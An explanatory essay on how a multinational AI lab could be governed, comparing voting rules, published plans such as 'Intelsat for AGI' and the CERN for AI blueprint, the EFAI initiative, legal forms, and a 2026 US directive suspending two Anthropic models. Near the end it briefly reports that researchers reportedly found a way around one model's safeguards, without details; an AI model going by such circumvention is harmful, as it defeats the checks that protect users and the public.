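# Governance of a Joint AI Lab: Membership, Voting and Decision Rights

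## What is a joint AI lab, and what would its members have to decide?

A joint AI lab is an organisation that several states fund, own and direct to build advanced AI. The founding states agree on a charter (a treaty or set of statutes) that sets out who decides what and by which rule. The lab then hires researchers, buys or borrows compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models) and trains models that the members own jointly.

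Europe has just started on something like a joint AI lab. The French presidency announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), a public-private venture, on 2 December 2026 in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The more detailed designs exist only on paper. The main one is "Intelsat for AGI", which the research institute Forethought sets out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches the most capable people at nearly every economically valuable cognitive task. Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites.

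A joint lab builds AI models, while a regulator judges models that others build. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates the two roles. Its Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance, while its Frontier AI Collaborative would get cutting-edge AI to countries that lack it and might build some itself. The difference matters for voting. Companies can keep building under the old standards while a regulator's members argue, but a year of argument among a joint lab's members either stops the work or leaves it to whoever happens to be in charge.

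Under a treaty that bans AI development, states mostly check that the others are complying. Unlike members of a joint lab, they have no director to appoint and no model to release. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a milder version, in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed defined thresholds and would convene other nations to draft treaties. A ban can also be combined with a joint lab. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that most of the gains from a joint project come from a monopoly on AGI development and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A legal monopoly would require a ban on development by everyone else.

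In a one-nation project, a single government makes the decisions and its allies can at most offer advice. A joint lab can be only slightly different. Forethought proposes giving countries other than the United States a real say over only a few decisions and leaving daily operations to Washington, arguing that this would make the project easier to agree on and less likely to become bureaucratic. How "joint" a lab is therefore depends on which decisions the other members vote on.

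### Who does what inside the lab

Member states sit and vote in the council. A director runs the lab and answers to the council. The staff (researchers, engineers, security people) know the most about any given model but normally have no vote. Many designs add a safety authority, a unit inside the lab that judges technical risk and may have the power to stop work.

Real organisations vary a good deal on this pattern. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a general conference of all its members and a board of 35, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). In its early years, Intelsat was managed by an American company, Comsat. The host state, where the staff or the data centres are, also has power over the lab, because its police can enter the building whatever voting rights the charter gives it.

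A reserved decision is one that only the council can make under the charter. The director, or someone the director delegates to, makes all other decisions.

### One model, from proposal to release

If the lab's researchers want to train a larger model than their last, the director takes an estimate of the compute, staff and electricity to the council, and the members vote on the budget. They will probably vote a year or more ahead, which means paying for models that nobody has designed yet.

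Somebody must then authorise the *start of training*. A training run is the computation that produces a new model, and it can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Approving a run is a separate decision from approving the money, because it depends on the model's size, its training data, and the tests the team will carry out during training. A director with an approved budget could reasonably claim that this decision belongs to management.

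*Continued training* is the decision most easily overlooked. Engineers save and test copies of the model during the training run, and one of these copies might prove unexpectedly good at, for example, finding flaws in software or planning a chemical synthesis. Unless the charter gives someone the job of asking whether the run should go on, it will continue by default.

The next step is *internal use*. Staff use the model to write code and run experiments, perhaps to help develop its successor, well before the public hears of it. This may not look like deployment because the model hasn't been released outside the lab, but a model with access to the lab's computers can already do damage there. Member governments will also want to know whether they get access at this stage and for what purposes, since a health ministry and an air force would use the model quite differently.

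*External release* usually means that outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the lab's machines, so the lab can monitor how they use it and cut off their access. *Release of weights* goes further, because anyone who holds the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can run the model. The lab might publish the weights or only give each member government a copy. In a lab with twelve members, giving out copies would create twelve more places from which the weights could leak.

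At any of these points, someone may call for a *pause*, a binding halt to training or deployment that lasts until a stated condition is met or a vote lifts it. The council might vote for a pause, the safety authority might order one, or a trigger might start one. A trigger is a measurable condition in the charter that starts a pause without a vote. The last decision is the *restart*, which needs its own rule because if three of ten members can stop the lab and eight must agree to restart it, those three can keep it closed permanently.

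### The basic voting rules

The examples in this table come from Forethought's overview.

| Rule | When a proposal passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member agrees, or at least none objects | NATO, the Western military alliance |
| Simple majority | More than half the votes are in favour | The UN General Assembly, on ordinary business |
| Supermajority | A required share above one half is in favour | The World Health Organization needs two thirds to appoint its Director-General |
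| Weighted vote | Enough votes are in favour, and members hold unequal numbers of them | In ITER, the international fusion project, the EU has about 45.6% of the votes and six other members about 9.1% each |
| Double majority | The proposal passes two separate counts | In the Council of the EU, 55% of member states with 65% of the population |
| Veto | No member with the right to block it does so | In the UN Security Council, nine of 15 votes and no permanent member against |

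Founders often combine these. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses weighted votes and requires 85% of them to amend its rules. The United States is the only member with enough votes to stop an amendment alone, so it has a veto in practice. The smallest group whose refusal stops a decision is called a blocking minority, and here the United States forms one by itself. A member's share of the votes does not show how often its vote changes the result, which theorists call voting power.

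### Slow decisions or lost votes

A voting rule that requires more states to agree makes bargaining longer and harder, while one that requires fewer lets the winning side override more states. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) calls these problems decision costs and exploitation costs, respectively.

The reasoning goes back to Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing how many people, K out of N, must agree to a decision, before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. The loss a person expects from decisions made against their wishes falls as K rises, and reaches zero when K equals N, because nobody consents to their own injury. The time and effort needed to reach agreement rise with K. The best rule is the K that minimizes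 the sum of the two.

Bargaining costs jump, though, when a decision must be unanimous. If seven of ten members must agree and one asks for too much, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity they need every vote, so the most stubborn members gain the most. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) recounts how Turkey alone blocked NATO's planning for the 2011 military campaign in Libya. Turkey wanted NATO to control the campaign, rather than a coalition that included France.

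Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a lab has ten members and K of them must agree to pass a decision. Let the expected loss from lost votes be 10 − K and the effort of reaching agreement be K²/12, measured in the same units. The total is 7.1 if five must agree, 7.0 for six and 7.1 for seven, so six of ten is the best rule. If each lost vote hurts half as much again, the loss becomes 1.5 × (10 − K). The total for six of ten rises to 9.0, and the lowest total is 8.25, at nine of ten. (Real bargaining effort would climb faster than K²/12 near unanimity, which would lower the best threshold somewhat.) The same members should therefore want different rules for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock drew that conclusion for governments in general, and it seems compelling for a lab that must vote on both office leases and the release of weights.

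There is a little evidence that strict rules slow things down. Forethought cites a survey of roughly 1,000 delegates to about 50 international organisations, in which delegates rated their organisation's problem-solving lower where it decided by consensus. The survey measured opinions rather than results. Posner and Sykes judge every rule now in use unsatisfactory in some way. They favour quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, but concede that it may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

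### Which rules states actually choose

Forethought reports that, of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, around 45% adopted majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. The figures come from Blake and Payton, who looked up the organisations' founding rules. They are worth checking, because Forethought's overview is a rough note written in about 20 hours with a lot of help from language models. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, trimmed Blake and Payton's list slightly and extended it to 2014. It found similar shares among 264 organisations, with 122 (46%) using majority voting, 94 (36%) unanimity and 48 (18%) weighted voting.

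Blake and Payton recorded one rule for each organisation, the one its highest body used for ordinary business when the organisation began. They counted supermajority rules as "majority" if each state had one vote. An organisation that decides most things by simple majority but needs unanimity to admit a member appears only under majority. Their statistics therefore leave out exceptional decisions, which matter most for a joint lab.

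Formal rules also differ from practice. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, built a separate dataset of 219 organisations and found that over 40% used consensus by 2012, meaning that members talk until nobody objects instead of voting. For example, the World Trade Organization's formal rule is a simple majority with one vote per state, but it decides by consensus (Payton 2010). Blake and Payton think the formal rule still matters, because members know who would win if it came to a vote. At the IMF, a "consensus" tends to mean that the directors in favour already hold enough votes.

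Blake and Payton's data suggest which voting rules the founders of a joint lab might choose. The chance of unanimity is about one in two when five states found an organisation, about one in four when fifteen do, and almost zero above forty. Organisations focused on security are 48 percentage points more likely to use unanimity. Banks and funds, where a few members supply the money, are 76 points more likely to use weighted voting, and having a major power among the founders adds a further eight. These are correlations, and Blake and Payton call the analysis preliminary. A joint AI lab would have few members and a security purpose, and one or two members would probably provide most of the funding. It would therefore resemble both the organisations that tend to choose unanimity and those that tend to choose weighted voting.

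### Why AI strains these rules

Slow decision-making is an obvious problem for a joint lab. Developers can replace a model within weeks, so a council that meets every quarter may find that the model on its agenda is already out of date. International bodies rarely work that fast. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968, and its projects usually last one to two years, according to Forethought's overview. Ho and colleagues expected that even a standard-setter would struggle to keep up with AI. A joint lab would find it harder still, since its members would sometimes have to vote on a training run already in progress.

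Unanimity protects every member only if withholding consent keeps things as they were, which it does not do during a training run. If stopping a run requires a unanimous vote, one member can keep the others exposed to a danger they have all noticed. The charter therefore has to set a default outcome for when the members reach no decision.

Nobody can recall a copied model, so a state that loses a vote on releasing weights cannot undo the release with a later vote, whereas a state that loses a vote on an IMF loan loses some money and can try again next year. In Posner and Sykes's framework, permanence makes losing a vote more harmful, which favors a stricter voting rule, while speed makes slow decisions more harmful, which favors a looser one. Both pressures can apply to the same decision at the same time.

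Members may also disagree about how dangerous a model is. Agencies with weighted votes tend to run smoothly partly because they have objective criteria for their decisions, according to an older study of economic organisations by Stephen Zamora that Forethought summarises. The IMF, for example, can put a country's output and reserves into a formula. Nothing comparable exists for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Two governments can read the same test results and disagree about whether the model is a weapon or a good chemistry assistant. A member whose own companies are behind also has an incentive to call the lab's newest model dangerous, and the rest of the council will have trouble telling whether its concern is sincere.

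## What do the published plans say about votes, vetoes and safety?

In the most detailed published plan, the United States usually makes the final decision when members disagree about whether a model is dangerous. In the main European plan, a board of member governments decides. EFAI, the only lab under way, does not seem to have public rules on this yet.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed an early plan that went further than any of these. MAGIC would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build narrow AI models, and the signatories would share the benefits of the advanced ones. The paper sets aside whether governments would accept a moratorium and which laws would enforce it. Later plans kept part of the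 monopoly and covered voting in more detail.

### A lab with one dominant shareholder

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wrote "Intelsat for AGI" and attached a draft treaty in plain English. He presents it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but he thinks people can criticise a concrete plan more usefully than a vague one.

MacAskill's plan has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, although it makes most of the world's advanced chips, because excluding it would make it easier for China to join. Taiwan and China could both join later as non-founding members. He concedes that the list is unjust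 to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone besides the United States a say.

Members buy equity in the project and vote in proportion to it. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Later entrants, including very large companies, can buy another 23% in stages, which would pay for successive training runs. Companies that buy equity get a financial return but no votes. The last 10% goes to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have agreed to stop training frontier models. Half of that is split equally by country and half by population. These countries also get cheap, restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that keep training frontier models lose all AI-related trade.

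A board of governors oversees the project, with a seat for each country that has made more than 1% of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold well under 1%. It would then have no seat despite being a founder, unless the charter made an exception.

Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The United States can therefore block any decision, and any four founding members can block a major one.

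MacAskill argues for sharing power partly because few elected leaders want to rule as dictators, so the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of nine leaders independently had a one-in-twenty chance of wanting to seize power, the chance that at least five of them did would be about one in 30,000.

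But the argument assumes that the leaders count equally. When one country has 52% of the votes, the median vote is that country's. MacAskill's safeguard therefore applies only to the major decisions, where the founders are also counted equally. Everything else depends on the character of one president, as it would in a purely American project. A coalition gives some protection beyond the voting rule if its members can watch the work from inside, because an American government that wanted to misuse the lab would have to do so in front of eight allies.

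MacAskill's plan gives the United States so much because he thinks it would otherwise act alone. He says that by joining, it would share the cost with others, find talented foreigners more willing to take part, and get priority access to the best chips. He also suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they talk to Washington, so that together they could threaten to withhold chips or the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, or to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. He admits that many of these threats look far-fetched today, but thinks they would look less so if governments believed that AI was about to improve itself very quickly. He also thinks they might not need to be especially credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States.

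The less Washington gives up, the easier it is to get its signature, but the less the eight allies receive for their money and for giving up frontier training of their own. MacAskill argues that their realistic alternative is no say at all. Whether they would accept that argument probably depends on how close to AGI they believed the world to be.

### Contractors and a missing safety body

Under MacAskill's plan, the lab would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to train its models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This is meant to put the project far enough ahead of its rivals that it can slow down at dangerous moments. It would also bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill says he would gladly accept in exchange for developers who are able to stop and start. He thinks this will be possible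 only for a limited time. On the trend he cites, the largest run would cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments would find it hard to put that much, let alone ten times more, into one project.

Contracting out would put a company, with its own shareholders and lawyers, between the board and the model. Engineers who noticed something odd during a training run would work for that company. The three companies MacAskill names are all subject to American law, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. His safeguards are mostly technical, with shut-down switches that every founding government could use and encrypted weights split among the founders.

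His main proposal has no separate safety authority, but safety appears in the founding purpose and in the draft treaty's definitions. A "safe" model is one that the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and that cannot help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan, such as making a new biological weapon. A "secure" model is one that cannot be stolen even in a state-level cyberattack. These definitions are demanding, but with no separate body to apply them, that job would fall to the board of governors or the contractor. If a model's safety counted as an ordinary question, the United States could decide it alone.

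The draft treaty does give one technical judgement to experts. A committee decides whether a system counts as AGI when this is unclear. The treaty's arrangements are temporary, and members must agree on permanent ones within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. A finding that AGI has arrived would therefore start the five-year period for renegotiating the whole arrangement, including votes. A member that liked its interim share would have a reason to want that finding delayed, so how members choose the committee matters more than its modest place in the text suggests.

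### Expert boards under a board of governments

The European plan responds mainly to a different worry, that Europe will depend on AI that it neither builds nor trusts. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for an AI counterpart to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states own together. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes an institutional design for a lab that would specialise in trustworthy general-purpose AI.

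Despite the name, the design is based more on ARPA, the American defence research agency, than on CERN. ARPA-style agencies hire programme directors and give them money and a lot of freedom to pick projects. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that outside universities and companies do much of the research under such directors, while in-house teams do the work that needs tight security or a fast exchange of ideas.

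A Member Representative Board, representing the member countries, would guard the lab's mission. Two independent expert boards would give public feedback. The Mission Alignment board would check that the work stays true to the lab's goals and values, and the Scaling & Deployment board would look at how the lab's systems grow and are used. The experts could criticise a decision but not overrule it, because control would stay with the member countries.

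Publishing the board's warnings can constrain a government, because one that ignored its own experts and then had an accident would struggle to explain its decision to voters. This works best when the public can understand the danger and the board can describe it openly. The constraint would be weaker if the lab had to keep a model's most dangerous abilities secret, which is likely for the in-house work. The board's designers would have to decide what it may publish about a model that can, for example, break into computer systems.

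The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, and trusted partners in the EU's Horizon research programme such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Membership tiers would let others join later while protecting sensitive technology. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, with most of the money coming from the EU, the member countries and private partners. No single state would dominate as the United States does in MacAskill's plan, so no member could settle an argument by itself. That makes the voting rule more important, but the blueprint's summary does not include one.

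The two plans also leave daily decisions to different people. In MacAskill's plan, contractors would follow the instructions of a board that one country can control on most questions. In the European plan, programme directors would have wide discretion over what to fund, under a board of perhaps thirty governments. Large boards tend to meet rarely, and a programme director could start something risky between meetings without breaking any rule. Preventing harm would then depend largely on how early the Scaling & Deployment board heard of it.

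### Shares without a council

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes a third design, which has no council. One or more companies would build AGI, and investors worldwide could buy shares in them. A government would set the framework for responsible development, the companies would strengthen their own corporate governance, and states could add international agreements as far as feasible. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but argues that it is better than the alternatives, especially if AGI is only a few years away.

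This plan is attractive mainly because companies, shares and regulators already exist, so nobody would have to negotiate a treaty before work began. A foreign government could get a vote by buying stock, for instance through a sovereign wealth fund, and would have the same standing as a pension fund with an equal holding. The company's home government would also regulate it, and so could make the release of a model illegal, while a Brazilian or Indian shareholder could only vote against the release.

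Bostrom's plan relies on private shareholders having votes. Under MacAskill's plan, companies and individuals can hold shares in Intelsat for AGI, but only countries vote. MacAskill wants the project to be legitimate and acceptable to governments. However, investors would have less influence than they are used to, which might make it harder to raise money.

### EFAI

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) together with the European Commission. The initiative aims to build an open, non-profit research lab, according to the founders' announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The founders want the lab to take on research that is too slow for venture capital and needs too much computing power and engineering for universities. They are looking beyond large language models, the technology behind today's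 chatbots.

The lab has not opened. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI may already have been delayed. France, Germany and the Commission had earlier announced a European Frontier AI Initiative, also a non-profit. Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* put its launch in the first quarter of 2026, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, gave a target of late March. EFAI looks like the same project with five more governments and a slightly different name, though this is an inference from the overlap in backers and form. If so, the December launch came about eight months late.

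The founders expect to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits (the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl), have committed €800 million over five years. The states plan to contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year on public machines for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs (the chips that train most AI models) running day and night. If the €1 billion also has to last five years, EFAI's annual budget will be around a fiftieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought necessary, not counting the computing time.

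On these figures, whether governments or companies contribute more depends on the price assigned to computing time. The governments' five years of computing time comes to 500 million GPU-hours, which at €1.60 an hour is worth €800 million, the same as the private commitment. Not counting any other public money, the governments contribute more only if the price is higher than that. If EFAI's votes followed contributions, as they do in MacAskill's plan, the accounting price of a GPU-hour could determine who controlled the lab.

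EFAI does not appear to have published its statutes, a voting rule or an account of what its private funders get yet, so it is unclear whether votes will depend on contributions. The funders cannot receive dividends from a non-profit, but they could still want board seats, early access to results or a say over which problems the lab works on. AMD sells GPUs, so it also has a commercial interest in which hardware the lab buys. A charter would normally address this by barring a funder from voting on its own contracts.

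The only body known so far is an advisory committee. Its members include Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The committee might play a role similar to that of the expert boards in the CERN for AI blueprint, or its members might only lend their names to the project.

Some of the rules may be missing because the legal body does not exist yet. The founders plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which lets several EU states pool resources for digital projects, and Élysée reports that the Commission will speed up the approval. Eight states have used an EDIC to share digital services for education, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*. Each government's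 exact commitment is also undecided, according to Paperjam's *IA*, an article from Luxembourg. The seven are therefore bargaining over money and rules at the same time, and each can use one to get a better deal on the other.

Two published features of the plan will affect who controls the lab, whatever its statutes contain. The lab's computing time is on public machines, so a government that opposed a project could delay it without a vote by limiting access to its supercomputer. The founders have also promised an open lab based on open science. If "open" includes publishing model weights, they have already decided, in a press release, a question that MacAskill would put to a two-thirds vote of the members. If it covers only scientific papers, the statutes will need to specify that. The distinction will matter little while the lab's models are small and experimental, but a great deal if one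 of them turns out to be dangerous.

### The plans side by side

The table compares the three plans in which governments themselves are the members. The entries for CERN for AI follow the blueprint's executive summary.

| | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founding states; other countries and very large companies can buy in | EU and EEA states, plus partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Seven EU states, with the European Commission |
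| Voting rule | Votes follow equity. Simple majority for most decisions; for major ones, two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders | None in the summary | None public so far |
| Who can veto | The United States on everything; any four founders on major decisions | None in the summary | None public so far |
| Safety authority | No separate body in the main proposal | Two independent expert boards, which advise | An advisory committee, role unclear |
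| Who runs the work | AI companies under contract | Programme directors, with outside and in-house teams | A non-profit lab |
| Left open | Director, deadlock on major decisions, exit | Voting rule, deadlock, exit | Statutes, funders' rights, each state's contribution |

All three plans specify who the first members are, roughly where the money comes from and what kind of organisation does the research. Founders have to agree on these things before anything can start. Only MacAskill sets out a full voting rule, and even his main proposal does not cover how to appoint or dismiss a director, what happens if a major decision fails, or how a member leaves.

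His voting rule does solve part of the deadlock problem, though it doesn't mention deadlock. One country has 52% of the votes, so the board cannot get stuck on ordinary questions. It can still get stuck on major ones. If the members fail to agree on releasing weights, the weights stay where they are. If they fail to agree on the model's alignment target, the description of how it should behave, the contractor could train the new model on the old target or wait, and the plan does not specify which.

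Withdrawal is awkward for a similar reason. A founder that left Intelsat for AGI would still have its shares, its shut-down switch and its piece of the encrypted weights. The others would presumably want all three back, but they would have little to bargain with unless the charter already covered withdrawal.

Under a contracting plan, the head of the contracted company would in practice do much of the director's job, choosing the staff and deciding which problems reached the board. That person would answer to the company's own directors, and the member states would have no vote on the appointment.

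## What legal form could the lab take?

A charter's voting rules bind only the states that sign it, but the lab's legal form also affects outsiders who deal with it, such as landlords, chip suppliers and police officers. The form largely determines whether the lab has legal personality, which lets it own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and whether it has immunity, which prevents national courts and officials from acting against it. It also affects how soon the lab can open and how hard its rules are to change. Governments have run comparable projects as treaty organisations, companies, EU bodies called Joint Undertakings, and partnerships in which each state keeps its own part.

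### Treaty organisations

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives CERN legal personality in every member state and makes the director-general its legal representative, who can sign for it. The convention itself granted no immunity. CERN had to agree with each member on "such privileges and immunities, if any," as both thought necessary, and to make a fuller agreement with any country that hosted a laboratory. The members drew up a common protocol on immunities only in 2004, according to the legal publisher Tax-Fin-Lex.

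ITER's founders settled more at the start. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives ITER immunity in every member's territory as far as its work requires. ITER must still obey the law of France, where the reactor stands, on nuclear safety, public health, licensing, the environment and protection from malicious acts. Any council decision on those subjects needs the consent of the "Host Party", which is Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community, rather than France. Euratom therefore has a veto, but the other members agreed to it and it covers only those subjects.

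Anyone ITER harmed would have trouble suing it. ITER promises to compensate people where it is legally liable, but that promise does not waive its immunity, which only a unanimous council can do. If the compensation exceeds ITER's budget and insurance, the members must consult about raising the budget, which also takes a unanimous vote. No member is liable for ITER's debts, so a single government could hold up a payment. This would matter more for an AI lab than for a reactor, because a model that helped criminals break into hospital computers could injure people in dozens of countries, including some with no seat on the council.

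CERN's treaty entered into force fifteen months after it was signed and ITER's after eleven, though both followed years of planning. CERN's treaty could take effect before every parliament had ratified it. It needed only seven ratifications, provided that they covered 75% of the contributions and included Switzerland, the host. Changing a treaty is harder, because every member must accept the new text. The amendments that CERN's council recommended in December 1967 took effect in January 1971.

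### Companies that states own

European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, belongs to a non-profit limited liability company under German law. The company's shareholders are research institutions from the participating countries. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the company existed two months before the governments signed their convention in November 2009. The United Nations' *Convention concerning the construction and operation of a European X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2009) shows that the treaty applied provisionally from the day of signature but entered fully into force only in December 2018. By then, scientists had been using the laser for more than a year.

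A German limited company is subject to German law, its managing directors sign for it, and anyone can sue it in the ordinary courts. Shareholders with three quarters of the votes cast can change its articles, unless the articles require more. The founders of a joint lab would probably want to make some clauses harder to change, and they could put those in a treaty alongside the company.

Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, works in this way. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and two German utilities own the rest. Managers run the business, while a committee of the British, Dutch and German governments supervises secrecy, safeguards and technology transfers. Each government has a veto on the committee. The three governments signed the underlying treaty, the *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (UK government, 1970), in March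 1970, and it entered into force sixteen months later. For Urenco's plant in New Mexico, they also rely on a 1992 agreement with the United States, according to a later UK government treaty text. They wanted promises from the US government itself, even though the plant also had to satisfy American regulators.

The case for a company is mostly practical. Founders can register one in weeks, pay market salaries and sell shares to private investors, and suppliers and banks know how to deal with companies. A company could easily accommodate the equity and votes in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". It would also be easier to hold to account than ITER, since anyone the company injures can sue it.

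However, shareholders' rights can be weaker than treaty rights against a host state. They come from the company law of the country where the company is registered, and that country's parliament can rewrite it. International law offers little help. In 1970 the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim against Spain over the ruin of Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company with mostly Belgian shareholders. The court held that normally only Canada could complain of harm to the company, while Belgium could complain only of harm to the shareholders' own rights, such as votes and dividends. If a joint lab were an American company, Japan or Germany probably couldn't complain under this rule about an order that shut down the lab's models but left everyone's votes intact. Many investment treaties now let shareholders claim compensation directly, but an award can take years and doesn't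 restore access to a model.

### EU Joint Undertakings

EuroHPC, which buys and runs supercomputers for Europe, is a Joint Undertaking. The Council of the EU creates such a body by regulation so that public bodies and companies can fund research together. An executive director signs on its behalf, EU law governs it, and the EU's Court of Justice hears claims for damages against it. It also shares the EU's immunities, which apply only inside the EU. No national authority there may search its premises or seize its property without the court's permission, so an EU country that hosted a Joint Undertaking would have less legal power over it than over a company.

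For "Building CERN for AI", the Centre for Future Generations asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare existing legal models. Petropoulos and colleagues report that the analysis covered six: CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, the EU's consortia for shared research facilities, and Imec, a Belgian non-profit that researches chips. The lab needed a legal form that allowed flexible hiring, mixed public and private money, commercial products, shared benefits, public control, full membership for friendly non-EU countries and a quick start.

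The Good Lobby favoured a customised Joint Undertaking, which can take private money, set its own pay and, if its board agrees, distribute profits. A CERN-style treaty would take too long, while the European Research Council's form cannot act as a legal entity or do joint research with companies. Speed was a major reason for the choice, as EuroHPC, an existing Joint Undertaking, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But the Commission ran EuroHPC for almost two more years before it became autonomous, so the ten-month figure somewhat overstates how quickly it was set up. Petropoulos and colleagues themselves call EuroHPC a cautionary tale on governance. It had only 36 staff after its 2023 recruitment drive, and its rules did not clearly divide duties between the board and the executive director.

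None of the seven requirements covers who could shut the lab down, or what would protect it from its host. A Joint Undertaking also has a drawback for the non-EU countries that the blueprint wants as full members. The Council of the EU can rewrite its regulation by qualified majority, and in 2024 the Council took under five months to add AI computing for start-ups to EuroHPC's tasks. That speed suits AI, but Britain, Switzerland and Canada would have no vote on changes to the lab's founding rules, while EU states outside the lab would. EFAI's planned legal form, the EDIC, also rests on EU law.

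### Partnerships in which each state keeps its own part

The International Space Station has no legal personality, so nobody can sign agreements on its behalf. Under the agreement that its partner governments signed in January 1998, each partner registers the modules it supplies and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals on board. For patent purposes, an invention made in the Japanese module is treated as made in Japan. The partners gave up most damage claims against each other, and amending the agreement requires every partner's written consent. The agreement entered into force only in March 2001, but the partners applied it provisionally and launched the first module in November 1998.

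In an AI version, each country would own its data centre and bring it under the common programme by agreement. This would prevent any host from seizing the whole lab, but a council could not order a member to switch off its machines. A single training run is also harder to divide than a space station, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The partners could more easily divide up testing, data work or the training of separate models.

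The International Space Station shows one benefit of keeping the parts separate. From 2011 to 2020, American astronauts could reach it only on Russian spacecraft, while the Russian section drew some of its power from American solar panels. Relations between the two governments worsened sharply in 2014, but neither cut the other off, probably in part because each needed what the other controlled.

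| | Treaty organisation | Company | Joint Undertaking | Partnership of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | CERN, ITER | European XFEL, Urenco | EuroHPC | International Space Station |
| Who can sign for it | Director-general | Managing directors | Executive director | Nobody; each partner signs for itself |
| Who can sue it | Few people, unless the organisation waives immunity | Anyone, in ordinary courts | Injured parties, at the EU's Court of Justice | Nobody; claims go to a partner |
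| Whose law applies | Its treaty, plus any host law the treaty names | The country of registration | EU law | Each partner's own, in its own part |
| Time to set up | 11 to 15 months from signature | Weeks, but longer for a treaty alongside | 10 months from proposal (EuroHPC) | 38 months from signature, with provisional use from the start |
| Changing the rules | Every member must accept | Three quarters of votes by default in Germany | Qualified majority of EU states | Every partner must accept |

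### The American order of June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are AI models from Anthropic with the same underlying abilities, including a strong ability to find software flaws. Fable had more safeguards and was for the general public, while Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test such models for up to 30 days before release.

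Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls instead. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

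Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. The letter gave no details. Anthropic answered that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too, and that applying such a standard would halt almost every new release. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

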